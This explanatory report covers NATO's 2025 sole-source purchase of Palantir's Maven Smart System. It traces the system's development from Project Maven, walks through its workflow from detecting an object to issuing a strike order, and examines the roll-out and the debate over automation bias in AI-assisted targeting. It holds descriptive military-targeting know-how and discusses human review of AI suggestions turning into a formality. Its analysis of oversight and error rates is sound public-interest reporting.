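# NATO's 2025 purchase of Palantir's Maven Smart System

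## What the Maven Smart System does and where it came from

On 25 March 2025 the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which supplies the alliance's information technology, bought the Maven Smart System, a military software system, from the American company Palantir Technologies. Allied Command Operations (ACO), which plans and runs NATO's military operations, uses the system. NCIA announced the purchase on 14 April in *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025).

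Maven Smart System NATO (MSS NATO) is a version of the Maven Smart System (MSS), which Palantir first built for the US military. MSS combines data from satellites, drones, radars and written reports, displays it on a map, and helps staff take a possible target from first sighting to strike order. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown University study of how US soldiers helped develop MSS, classes it as a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends a decision that a person is meant to take. MSS is one of several products of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, but officials and reporters often call both "Maven". Some accounts of the NATO purchase wrongly name the NATO Support and Procurement Agency as the buyer.

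### From drone video to targeting software

Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven on 26 April 2017 with a Department of Defense memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. Work wanted machine learning across the Pentagon, starting with drone video. American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it went unreviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Work told the new team to label footage, obtain algorithms to detect and classify objects in it, find the computing power to run them, and fit the results into existing programmes in 90-day sprints. Maven was first used in the campaign against Islamic State.

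The technique is computer vision. People mark vehicles, buildings and other objects in a large set of images, and a model trained on them learns to mark similar objects in new images. The team started with six members, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, one of its leaders, said in an early Department of Defense account that the immediate focus was 38 classes of objects. A detection alone puts a box around an object in a picture but doesn't give its location on the ground. The team therefore paired its algorithm with Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps tool that worked out an object's coordinates and placed it on a map, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

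Google, an early technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against the company's part in military AI, and Palantir took its place shortly afterwards. When Google left, the project was mainly for recognising objects in drone footage. The targeting software that NATO later bought was developed after that.

Palantir built the Maven Smart System with many other companies, and Probasco counted at least 21 that took part. The contractor ECS Federal acted as integrator, bringing in software firms and dropping them as needs changed. Palantir was one of these firms until the Pentagon made it joint prime contractor with ECS, because it had become the main supplier of the user interface and workflow software. Several other vendors supplied computer-vision algorithms. Palantir's strength in the programme thus came more from the software that combines data and lets people work with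 it than from the computer-vision models.

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps shifted Maven from helping analysts to helping artillery through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), which excerpts a Bloomberg report, describes a test one evening in the summer of 2020 at the corps' base in North Carolina. An AI program scanned satellite images, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm the target. Once they had, the system sent a message to a HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher. The corps repeated and expanded such tests in 90-day cycles, with engineers sitting beside the soldiers. Probasco's interviewees described friction in the Pentagon between intelligence staff and the artillery side, some of it over money that intelligence planners had meant to spend on analysis.

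Around 2022 the Pentagon divided the work. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles satellite imagery and maps, took the computer-vision models, while the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) paid for the MSS licences and managed the text-based functions. Because of this split, reference works give two dates for Maven becoming a "program of record", the Pentagon's term for a programme with its own lasting place in the budget. NGA's share gained that status in 2023. MSS did not, and in 2024 Probasco still described the Scarlet Dragon version as lacking guaranteed long-term funds. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that MSS become a program of record by the end of the fiscal year in September, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026). The same memo moved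 oversight of MSS from NGA to the CDAO and gave future contracting with Palantir to the Army, according to *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system, memo says* (2026), a Reuters story published by Aaj TV. On 22 September, eight days before the deadline, Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) still described the transition as something Feinberg had directed and did not report that it was complete.

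In May 2024 the US Army awarded Palantir a five-year contract worth $480 million to take MSS from prototype to production, for thousands of users at five regional and functional commands and on the Joint Staff (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Both figures are the most the government may order under the contract, not the amount it has spent. NATO signed its contract between these two decisions, when MSS had been in production for less than a year.

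Use of MSS has grown steeply since then. It reportedly had more than 20,000 US users in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Every US combatant command used it by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Pentagon has requested more than $1.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to widen access further, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's nascent BOND program informed Feinberg's new 'Funding Palantir' memo* (2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems.

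### One vehicle, from image to order

Suppose a drone passes over an armoured vehicle standing under trees beside a road. Following that vehicle through MSS is the easiest way to see what the system does. Most of this account comes from CSIS, which drew on Pentagon demonstrations and unpublished Palantir documents, and from Probasco, whose team watched a development exercise in June 2023. Both describe the American version. Demonstrations show what software can do when its owners present it, which may differ from how tired staff use it at night.

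MSS is software that takes in feeds from the sensors and databases connected to it. At US Central Command in 2024, it drew on 179 data sources. NATO's version receives imagery from member states. NATO officers have published the number of connected systems, but not the number of sensors.

**A model marks a possible object.** A computer-vision model examines the image and draws a labeled yellow box around the vehicle. No person has reviewed the detection yet, and the box may surround a tractor or a decoy. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises noticed that a detection algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and operators sometimes switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. This step is documented only for the US version. NCIA lists machine learning and targeting among the features of MSS NATO but does not describe object detection in images.

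Maven links an object to other reports through what Palantir calls an ontology, a shared data model that turns records from different systems into common objects, such as a unit, a vehicle or a target. Suppose one system holds a picture of a vehicle, another holds a radar track of something moving at almost the same spot an hour earlier, and a third holds a written report that places an armoured company in the district. The ontology defines what counts as a "vehicle" for all three systems, with properties such as position, time and type, and relations such as "belongs to this unit". Software converts the records into that form, so an analyst who opens the vehicle's entry can see the picture, the track and the report together.

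Linking data is dull work and probably the most valuable thing MSS does. Cukor recalled that before such tools, his people spent 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. But linking can mislead an analyst, because two sources will seem to agree even if the radar track belonged to a different vehicle. Neither CSIS nor Probasco says whether software or a person makes the final decision on such a match. NATO's system includes this linking layer, called the ontology. Officers of Task Force Maven, the small team introducing the system across ACO from its headquarters in Belgium (SHAPE), describe the ontology as one of their main achievements.

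**Software adds the vehicle to a shared live map.** It appears as a symbol next to friendly units and other known objects. MSS can restrict data by role and clearance, so two users may see different maps. Probasco notes that these restrictions helped NATO members take part in a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* documents the map for NATO too, with a picture from a Task Force Maven video.

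**A person accepts or rejects it.** An analyst first checks that the label is correct, for example that the object really is an armoured vehicle. People must then decide whether it is a lawful and valid target and whether to strike it, which in the American process goes up the chain of command for approval. MSS carries the request and records the answer. A correct label does not settle whether a strike is lawful, since an armoured vehicle may be an ambulance or its crew may have surrendered. NATO's officers mention "targeting workflows" in MSS NATO but have not publicly described who approves what in them.

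**The software suggests a weapon.** If the commander approves, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or launchers that could hit the vehicle. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel before choosing one. Scarlet Dragon crews practised ranking targets by urgency as a separate step, before they assigned any to a firing unit. The recommendation algorithm is documented only for the US version.

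The user orders the strike from the same screen, and MSS passes the order to a separate weapon, as it did with the rocket launcher in 2020. That weapon carries out the strike. Afterwards the user can watch the result through surveillance feeds and store a damage assessment.

How far MSS should go at this last step is unsettled even in Washington. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop in April 2026 that platforms for sharing a picture of the battlefield and for command and control are "two fundamentally different things", and that the new budget status could push MSS towards command and control. For NATO, the evidence is about intentions. *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, a report from the military-communications association AFCEA, quotes Colonel Arnel David, the US officer who directs Task Force Maven, as saying that his team was connecting "a multinational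 sensor-shooter kill chain". His chief of AI, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, wants machines to pass data directly to one another, involving people only when necessary. Neither man gave an example of MSS NATO sending an order to a weapon.

None of these seven steps needs a large language model, the kind of AI that works with text and answers questions. In the American version, such models are used separately from these steps. Staff can question an assistant about battlefield conditions, upload documents for analysis, or build small functions without writing code. Another tool helps decide which intelligence the United States may release to partners. A former NGA technology chief said that language models can also read through thousands of computer-vision detections and look for patterns over time, a use closer to choosing targets than answering staff questions is. Anthropic's Claude had powered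 these features in the US version up to the time CSIS wrote, by which point the Pentagon had ordered its removal because of a contract dispute.

### What NATO's version contains

NCIA said in April 2025 that MSS NATO was meant to combine intelligence and support targeting, help commanders understand and plan for the battlefield, and speed up decisions. It promised language models and other generative AI from the start. The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), a SHAPE release, reports that the platform supports any AI model and gives France's Mistral AI and the American company Meta as examples, with more to come. It does not name the models or the tasks that staff give them, so the American list of language-model tools is only a guide to what NATO could have.

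According to the same release, the system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026. NCIA confirmed in a letter four days later that MSS NATO met all of ACO's requirements, and a separate NATO board cleared it to run on the alliance's classified network.

Shortly before that approval, David told a Brussels conference that his team had integrated 15 systems in less than a year. Lubecke named three of them in AFCEA's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*: the joint targeting system, the alliance's Intelligence Functional Services, and Joint Operations Center Watch. Moving data between an intelligence system and a targeting system is the ontology step from the example above, so NATO has reproduced this part of the American design most clearly.

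Palantir's engineers supply the platform, and military staff have built about 50 applications on top of it. David counted just under 50 at the conference, and in a post on 30 June he wrote of more than 50, built during 2025. The purpose of most of them is not public. One documented use of MSS is in training. At exercise Steadfast Deterrence in 2026, NATO used it to automate the scripting of events and the responses of the opposing force. The Joint Warfare Centre, NATO's training headquarters in Norway, had used it in Steadfast Duel in 2025. By mid-2026 the system had more than 10,000 users.

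Other firms' software can connect to MSS. After an industry day in November 2025, the task force connected products from companies in France, Germany, Finland and the United Kingdom. NATO DIANA, the alliance's technology accelerator, has since run a competition for AI tools for operational planning. David said DIANA had picked 10 prototypes from 425 applications for integration into MSS.

Lubecke gave AFCEA the most concrete example of how MSS NATO treats a piece of data. A country gives NATO a commercial image on the condition that it is "not for targeting". If the imagined vehicle appears in that image and the condition is written only in an email, an officer who reads the email will comply, but a colleague who receives the image without the condition may put the vehicle on a target list in good faith.

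In MSS NATO, staff can write the condition into the image's metadata, the machine-readable information attached to a file. When someone opens a targeting workflow for that stretch of road, the software checks the tag and leaves the image out, so the officer cannot use it there by mistake. An intelligence analyst can presumably still open the image, since the block applies to targeting. Lubecke added that such restrictions are cryptographically bound to the data as it moves between systems, which is meant to prevent the tag from being lost in transit. This is consistent with David's statement, reported by Rozouvan, that MSS NATO complies with STANAG 4774 and 4778, the NATO standards for writing such labels and binding them to data.

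This safeguard is a fixed rule that uses no AI, and NATO personnel responsible for the data decide what it contains. That makes it more predictable than a trained model, but it can only enforce a tag that someone has entered correctly. If a detection model marks the vehicle in the restricted image, and the ontology then creates a vehicle record with coordinates, a targeting officer could act on the coordinates without needing the image. The country's condition holds only if the new record inherits the image's tag, and Lubecke did not say whether it does.

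## The case for buying a proven system quickly

NATO bought MSS because its headquarters held more data than their staff could use, in systems that did not connect. "We're drowning with data, but we're starving for wisdom and strategic insight," David said at the Brussels conference, which AFCEA covered. He added that no AI model of any kind can give a commander the whole picture if it is pointed at only one system. On this view, NATO had to connect its systems before AI could help it much.

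NATO members have bought incompatible equipment for decades, including radios that cannot reach foreign models and fuel nozzles that do not fit foreign tanks, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension*. NATO tried to solve this problem for software through federated mission networking, which grew out of the trouble allies had connecting their systems in Afghanistan. Lubecke told AFCEA that the effort had spent a decade making "incremental, really hard progress", while his own team reached milestones in days or weeks.

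ACO hoped to keep the existing systems running and link them. Rozouvan's report for the defence publisher Janes, *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, quotes a March 2025 SHAPE magazine in which ACO promised to share data from "older systems, third-party apps, and even custom solutions". No member would have to give up its own software first, which matters in an alliance of 32 governments, each with its own suppliers and budgets.

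NATO could have commissioned a similar system from scratch, but that would probably have taken much longer. Noah Sylvia of RUSI, a London defence think tank, said that military software typically takes years to buy, certify and deploy, and is out of date by then. He called NATO's six-month purchase "insane by defence standards" in a comment to the Financial Times, reproduced in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025). A new project would also have made early mistakes of the kind the US military had already worked through in the Scarlet Dragon exercises.

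A SHAPE representative told Janes that Maven was already "active and proven across nine different NATO nations" and contributing to real operations. US European Command was among its users, and because the same general leads that command and ACO, his two staffs would have one less barrier to working together if both used the same software. When NCIA announced the deal, General Markus Laubenthal, SHAPE's chief of staff, said that MSS NATO "adds a true operational value".

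### The contract

NCIA called the purchase of 25 March 2025 "one of the most expeditious in NATO's history", with six months between outlining the requirement and acquiring the system. The process therefore began in about September 2024.

A later figure makes the starting point less clear. According to NCIA's *Annual Report 2025*, the project went from funding approval to operational status in 18 months. NCIA does not say whether "operational status" means the interim capability it declared in December 2025 or the full capability then due in May 2026. If it means the interim capability, NATO approved the money around June 2024, some months before the six-month period began. If it means the full capability, approval came around November 2024, when the purchase was already under way. Either way the purchase was quick, but the six-month figure may leave out some of the preparation.

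The SHAPE representative confirmed to Janes that the allies agreed to a sole-source procurement, meaning a purchase from one chosen supplier without competing bids. The announcement mentions neither this nor the NATO Support and Procurement Agency, which some accounts wrongly identify as the buyer.

Neither NATO nor Palantir would comment on the terms of the deal, according to DefenseScoop's *NATO inks deal with Palantir for Maven AI system*, and Breaking Defense reported that its value was undisclosed. A figure of €480 million circulated in 2026, but nothing that NCIA or Palantir has said about the purchase supports it. The figure is probably a mix-up with the US Army's $480 million Maven contract, which DefenseScoop mentioned in the same article.

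The secrecy somewhat weakens the case for the deal. NATO can argue that it saved time, but outsiders cannot tell what it paid for that time, because there is no published price and there were no competing bids to compare it with.

### What a competition takes

NCIA normally asks companies to compete for its contracts, but it made an exception for Maven. In 2025 it awarded contracts worth €1.27 billion and sourced nearly all its requirements competitively, as it had over the previous three years.

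The usual method for large projects is international competitive bidding. One example began four days before the Maven signature, when NCIA gave notice of a tender to modernise the system that monitors and controls NATO's satellite communications. NCIA's *Notification of Intent to Invite Bids* (2025) sets out this calendar:

| Planned date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 March 2025 | NCIA notifies NATO governments that it intends to invite bids |
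| 28 April 2025 | Deadline for governments to nominate eligible companies |
| 30 July 2025 | NCIA issues the invitation to bid |
| 22 October 2025 | Deadline for bids |
| 28 February 2026 | NCIA awards the contract |

Much of the time goes on making the contest fair between countries. A company can get the bidding papers from NCIA only after its own government declares it eligible. Before the formal invitation, NCIA explains the technical factors to the eligible firms and asks for their views, so that they all understand the requirement the same way. It then scores the bids, weighting technical quality at 70 percent and price at 30 percent, and signs a single fixed-price contract with the winner. NCIA estimated this contract at almost €20 million, plus about €4 million for operation and maintenance.

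The planned award comes a little over eleven months after the notice, nearly twice as long as NATO took for the whole Maven purchase. The real gap is probably wider, because Maven's six months are counted from when NATO began outlining the requirement. By the time of the notice, NCIA had already summarised its requirements and could cite a 2024 decision by NATO's Investment Committee.

Still, the tender is only one case, and an imperfect comparison because it covers equipment and installation at ground terminals as well as software, with work planned into 2029. Its dates are also plans that may have slipped. NCIA reports that it has cut evaluations from months to weeks by setting fixed time limits and using other methods borrowed from allies. A competition for a system like Maven might therefore have taken less than eleven months, though it is unlikely to have finished within six.

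### No rival on the bench

NATO's arguments are good reasons to buy a finished product instead of developing one, but weaker reasons to skip comparing finished products. Nothing in NCIA's or SHAPE's account of the purchase suggests that staff tried a competing system on the same data before choosing MSS, so no known test shows that it was the best one available.

NATO has since shown that it can run such a comparison for command software. In July 2026 it awarded three contracts for a digital platform for air command and control, to the American companies Anduril and Palantir and to Athea. Each company installs its product in NATO's environment, where NATO evaluates it against operational requirements and realistic missions. The companies then submit final offers and NATO picks one, according to NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of Air Command and Control with key contract awards* (2026).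 Palantir may well win, but NATO will have evaluated the competing products before choosing it.

The air-command contest doesn't prove that NATO could have done the same with Maven in the winter of 2024–25. NCIA has not said how long the competition took to reach the three awards, and the companies signed before the evaluation began. Such a trial produces better knowledge but takes time, which SHAPE thought it lacked.

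The best defence of the single bidder is Maven's compatibility with systems that allies already use, and this has become clearer since the purchase. David told Forces News' *Nato wargame trains army of AI agents to counter Russian aggression* that NATO would connect its Maven to those of other countries with the same platform, which he called "peering", and named the United States, the United Kingdom, Poland and Sweden. If working directly with American forces was the main requirement, a rival had to match the number of allies already on Maven as well as its features, and none could do that by winning a trial. But the same reasoning would favour Palantir in every later purchase, which is one reason for the dispute over dependence on the company.

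Critics can also question how proven the system was in March 2025. The American version had been in production for less than a year. In the remarks Janes published, the SHAPE representative did not name the nine nations or say what each used Maven for. Wide use in US commands is evidence that the software runs and that officers find it useful, but it is weaker evidence that Maven can help with NATO's harder problem of sharing data among 32 governments that attach different conditions to it.

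NATO had an obvious chance to test Maven's interoperability at the Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise, where allies check whether their systems can exchange information. But an official at Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command responsible for modernisation, told Janes in April 2025 that Maven would be demonstrated there that year but not officially tested alongside other capabilities, for "technical reasons". This was an awkward omission because interoperability was the main argument for the purchase. NATO had some excuse, since it had signed the contract only weeks earlier, and the official looked forward to deeper involvement in the 2026 exercises.

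NATO bought MSS NATO before testing it. SHAPE's operators ran acceptance tests in July 2025, and the system passed. Testing after purchase can uncover faults and gives the supplier a reason to fix them, but it is much less likely to show that another product would have been better, because the buyer is no longer considering alternatives.

### The record since the contract

NATO first used the system in May 2025, in an exercise called Steadfast Deterrence. NCIA says it was integrated into the exercise within three weeks, and ACO had expected to start using it within 30 days of the April announcement. NATO therefore kept its narrow promise of speed. It also used the system in an exercise about two months before the acceptance tests, a large departure from the usual practice of testing a system before using it.

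In August the Joint Warfare Centre held a training course for more than 100 people, with one version for ordinary users and another for those who would build applications. Palantir's developers also attended and helped prepare scenes for the next exercise, Steadfast Duel 2025. David described that exercise as ACO's first real test of the technology, which suggests he saw its use in May as more of an introduction. Steadfast Duel was the first NATO exercise to train the alliance's three joint force commands, in Brunssum, Naples and Norfolk, at the same time. NCIA declared an interim operational capability in December.

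In *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*, Vice Admiral James Morley, Norfolk's deputy commander, told Rozouvan that SHAPE and Brunssum had the system in March 2026 and that Norfolk was due to get it in April or May. "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us," he said. He wanted clear constraints on the use of AI in decisions, and care over how data goes into the system and comes out.

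Adoption sped up over the next two months. By the end of Steadfast Deterrence 2026 on 13 May, all ACO headquarters were using MSS NATO, according to the Joint Warfare Centre. About 8,000 people took part in the exercise, and nearly 550 of the centre's own staff worked in the system. Those staff were running the exercise, however, and much of their work in Maven was planning and scripting it, which places different demands on a system than making command decisions under pressure.

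In June 2026, about 15 months after the contract and a few weeks after the May target, NCIA found that the system met all of ACO's requirements. NATO has not published those requirements, so outsiders know that ACO got what it ordered but can tell little about how demanding the order was. SHAPE also claimed slightly less than the headlines did. Its release, which the Joint Warfare Centre republished, announced full *technical* operational capability, with "further implementation" still to come at ACO's subordinate headquarters. All of those headquarters were already using the software in May, although the roll-out there was not finished.

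Full security accreditation is the milestone with the clearest practical effect. David said it allowed NATO to use the system "for everything, including exercises, missions, and activities" on the classified network. His team had earlier obtained authority to operate on NATO's secure network in under six months, which he called record-breaking. Accreditation means that NATO's security authorities accept the risk of running the software, but it doesn't show whether the software gives good advice.

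Accounts of the roll-out still differ. On 30 November 2026 Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reported that Maven had reached *initial* operating capability "earlier this year", which conflicts with both NCIA's and SHAPE's accounts and is probably an error. The article also says that the system is open to everyone in ACO and that NATO expects to extend it to the whole organisation.

The number of users is harder to interpret. NCIA planned full capability for "over 1,000 users", and the figure of more than 10,000 is David's own count. The number could have grown that much, particularly after an exercise with 8,000 participants, but the two figures may measure different things, because "user" can mean someone who opened an account for a nine-day exercise or a planner who works in the system every morning. NATO has not said how many people log in during an ordinary week.

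David told Forces News that generals and admirals support the system, but that a "frozen middle" of officers of about his own rank would rather "stick with the PowerPoint". He called their attitude dangerous but understandable. If many of the officers who prepare plans and briefings still prefer their old tools, the 10,000 accounts are a better measure of how many people have access to the system than of how many use it regularly.

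Almost all the figures here come from the people who bought the system, run it or train others to use it. That is normal for a classified military programme, and some of the claims would be hard to fake, because another NATO body had to approve the accreditation and thousands of people attended the exercises. Together, the claims make a convincing case that NATO got working software into its headquarters quickly.

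The evidence on whether commanders make better decisions with Maven is anecdotal. At a wargame at Oxford Brookes University in November 2026, Captain Justin Cobb, a staff officer for maritime air operations, asked the AI for a warning order, the document that tells units to prepare for a task. He gave it a detailed prompt, and it produced six pages in 45 seconds. He estimated that this saved two days on formatting and language alone. Cobb also said that the tool would not remove the need to train human experts.

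A headquarters that saves two days of staff time could spend it on thinking. But Cobb described how quickly a draft appeared, and did not say in the report how long the order took to check or whether it was better than one his staff would have written. NATO could find out by giving two staffs the same scenario, one with MSS and one with the older tools, and having officers judge the plans without knowing which staff used MSS. Neither NCIA's annual report nor SHAPE's announcement of full capability mentions such a comparison.

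## The dispute over AI in targeting

NATO's planners like Maven's speed, but that speed is also the main objection to using it for targeting. Critics say that people who have to approve many suggestions quickly may stop checking them. Supporters say that the software only informs decisions that people still make, and that better-informed people make fewer mistakes.

Nearly all the evidence on both sides comes from US forces, which have used the American version in war. It applies only indirectly to NATO, which has its own procedures. *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії*, a Ukrainian article by 24 Канал that retells a report in The Times, describes MSS NATO as a tool for tracking Russian troops, analysing intelligence and planning operations. There appears to be no public record of a strike that relied on MSS NATO.

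### Why defenders expect fewer mistakes

Defenders of MSS start by comparing it with earlier targeting methods. According to Probasco, soldiers without MSS collected data, sought permission and matched munitions to targets by hand, and could make errors at each stage. CSIS says staff also moved detections by hand between the older systems that MSS replaced. Staff could mistype a coordinate or leave out a warning in any of these transfers. MSS also shows civilian populations and friendly forces in the interface where the user picks a weapon, so an officer can notice a problem without phoning another office.

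*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, describes several cases that favour the technology. During one American raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom human screeners had missed. During the withdrawal from Kabul, a US drone strike conducted without Maven killed ten civilians, and a member of the Maven team later argued that they would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. Another team member, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, said that an algorithm would never have taken that shot.

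The last two are guesses about what would have happened, made by people who worked on the system. The raid is better evidence, though an algorithm that finds hidden people can just as easily expose civilians as protect them.

NATO's officers also argue that Maven improves accountability, as Lubecke told AFCEA. The software enforces restrictions such as the "not for targeting" tag, and the American version records each strike request, which gives an investigator more evidence than a phone call would. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported in November that the company was focusing on civilian protection ahead of a challenge in a divided Washington.

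### How approval can become a formality

Human approval protects civilians only if the reviewer might refuse. Automation bias, meaning undue trust in a machine's suggestions, makes refusal less likely because the reviewer either doesn't look for evidence against a suggestion or discounts any they find.

Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, has pressed this point since shortly after the purchase. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) noted that the debate had focused mostly on autonomous weapons and comparatively little on software that advises people.

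Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, describe how the bias could work in practice. The software filters and ranks information before an officer sees it, and the interface makes it hard to find out where the data came from or how good they are. As more suggestions arrive, people have less time for each and end up approving them without examining the intelligence behind them. Woodcock and Dorsey therefore defend what they call friction, the delays that give people time to doubt a target or check the law, which military buyers usually want to remove.

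In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let its models run fully autonomous weapons, which seemed to imply that the mere presence of a human was the central safeguard. *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (Villar, 2026) disputes that idea. According to The Stanford Daily's *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that AI can help reduce harm to civilians. But it also says that AI outputs may inform but must not replace human judgment in decisions on lawful targeting.

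CSIS is less concerned. It reasons that MSS can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour because people can validate the AI's labels. But that conclusion depends on how often and how carefully people check the labels, which can't be inferred from their ability to do so.

The critics' case also has a gap, since Woodcock and Dorsey present no measurements of how Maven's users respond to wrong suggestions. Probasco found some healthy distrust. Artillery soldiers at first doubted that AI would help them, and the operators who switched off failing algorithms had kept some of that doubt. But those operators were in exercises and could see the fault, whereas an outdated database entry can look exactly like a current one. Exercise planners could measure the bias directly by adding known false targets to the system and counting how many went undetected.

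### What is known about accuracy

When the Maven team first sent AI models to Somalia in 2017, special operators found them useless and disconnected them. According to Kraus, who cites Manson's book, the operators later found that the models could sometimes help them detect people and vehicles, but more than half of the detections were still wrong.

That figure predates MSS and describes first-generation models working on drone video. Kraus writes that the technology improved from 2018, and CSIS writes that the performance of MSS has risen dramatically since 2024, but neither gives an error rate for the models now in use. NATO does not appear to have published one for its version either.

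A single overall error rate would not settle much of the dispute. A model can raise few false alarms because it misses most of what is there, and it can do well in summer and badly in snow. Higher accuracy can also make automation bias worse. In a hypothetical case, users of a model that is wrong six times out of ten soon learn to check every detection. Users of a model that is wrong once in 200 times may approve hundreds of correct detections before a false one appears, and by then they have stopped expecting errors. At 1,000 detections a day, the better model still makes five errors daily, so a good detector needs different supervision from a poor one.

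Language models fail differently in that they can present false information with confidence, as Woodcock and Dorsey point out. They argue that such models are unsuited to legal reasoning or checking facts. A defender can answer that tired analysts also invent or overlook things. Woodcock and Dorsey reply that people and software produce the outcome together, so it makes little sense to compare one with the other. They are right, but their point doesn't favour either side until someone measures how staff perform with and without the software.

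### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known figure for Maven's efficiency comes from Probasco, whose team interviewed current and former members of the 18th Airborne Corps, officials in the Pentagon's intelligence office, and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024. The team reported that the corps's targeting cell of roughly 20 people could match the performance of an Iraq war cell that had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history.

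The study was not meant as an experiment, and Probasco does not explain how the two cells' performance was measured or give an error rate for either. The corps was shooting at practice targets, while the older cell worked in a war. The comparison is decent evidence that a small team using MSS can work fast, but it provides almost no evidence about the quality of the team's judgment.

The size of the reduction also matters to the critics' case. Probasco does not break down the 2,000 by role. Some presumably did dispensable clerical work, but others may have been the people who noticed when something looked wrong.

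Army leaders hoped to go further and have firing units make 1,000 good decisions in an hour. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a Pentagon ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. This seems to be the same goal, but their version is more alarming because the thousand decisions in Probasco's account include decisions to dismiss a target. If one cell of 20 people made all 1,000 decisions, with each person deciding alone, they would have an average of 72 seconds for each decision, though the work might be spread over many more people.

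### The Iran war

The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, MSS helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. The US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's view that the process leading to those decisions now moves so fast that it is becoming harder to cross-check.

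Critics, including Woodcock and Dorsey, often cite a figure of 5,000 targets in 96 hours. Dorsey calculates from this an average of 70 seconds to verify each target, according to Kort.news' *NAVO omarmt omstreden AI-systeem van Palantir* (2026), an AI-written digest of a report by the Dutch broadcaster NOS. Dividing 96 hours by 5,000 does give about 69 seconds, but that is the average interval between targets across the whole force, and nobody has shown that it was the time a reviewer had. Fifty teams working in parallel would have had about 58 minutes for each target.

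If *R* teams work without a break for a period *T* and share *N* targets equally, the average time per target is *T* × *R* / *N*. Published reports give *T* and *N* but not *R*.

The figure of 5,000 targets is probably wrong too. US Central Command (CENTCOM) head Admiral Brad Cooper said that his forces had struck nearly 2,000 targets in under 100 hours, according to the Kurdish outlet Rudaw. *Over 5,000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026), from the American think tank FPRI, counts munitions, which someone may have misreported as targets. US forces took about ten days to strike 5,000 targets. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) put the total at more than 11,000 after 29 days.

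| Targets | Period | Average interval, whole force | Time per target with 50 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (Woodcock and Dorsey) | 96 hours | 69 seconds | 58 minutes |
| 1,000 (CSIS) | first 24 hours | 86 seconds | 72 minutes |
| 2,000 (Cooper, in Rudaw) | 100 hours | 3 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| 11,000 (CENTCOM) | 29 days | 3 minutes 48 seconds | 3 hours 10 minutes |

Fifty teams is only an example. Real teams need sleep, and several people may have to review the same target in turn, both of which would shorten the time each person has. Preparation before the war would lengthen it. On the first day, US forces worked from a long-standing CENTCOM target list, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, so analysts could have studied some of those targets for weeks. A missile launcher that drove out of a tunnel on the third day may have had a few minutes of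 review, and an average would not show that difference. To work out how long people spent on review, one would need the number of reviewers and the date each target was prepared, as well as the totals.

According to GZERO Media, Manson reports that MSS could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. Over the first 29 days, the United States struck about 380 a day, so something other than target processing must have limited the number of strikes. CSIS suggests that after the first day CENTCOM was probably conserving its expensive long-range missiles. If so, officers could have spent longer checking fixed targets without striking fewer of them.

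The age of the target list weakens the objection that targets were chosen too hastily, but it raises the concern that the list may have been out of date. On the first day of the war, American forces bombed a school in Minab and killed at least 157 people, 120 of them schoolchildren. Woodcock and Dorsey draw on press reports and a documentary in which a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst describes how the agency maintained its target database. The agency's rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but records went far longer without review, and analysts' warnings changed little. Someone had reportedly questioned the school's classification years earlier.

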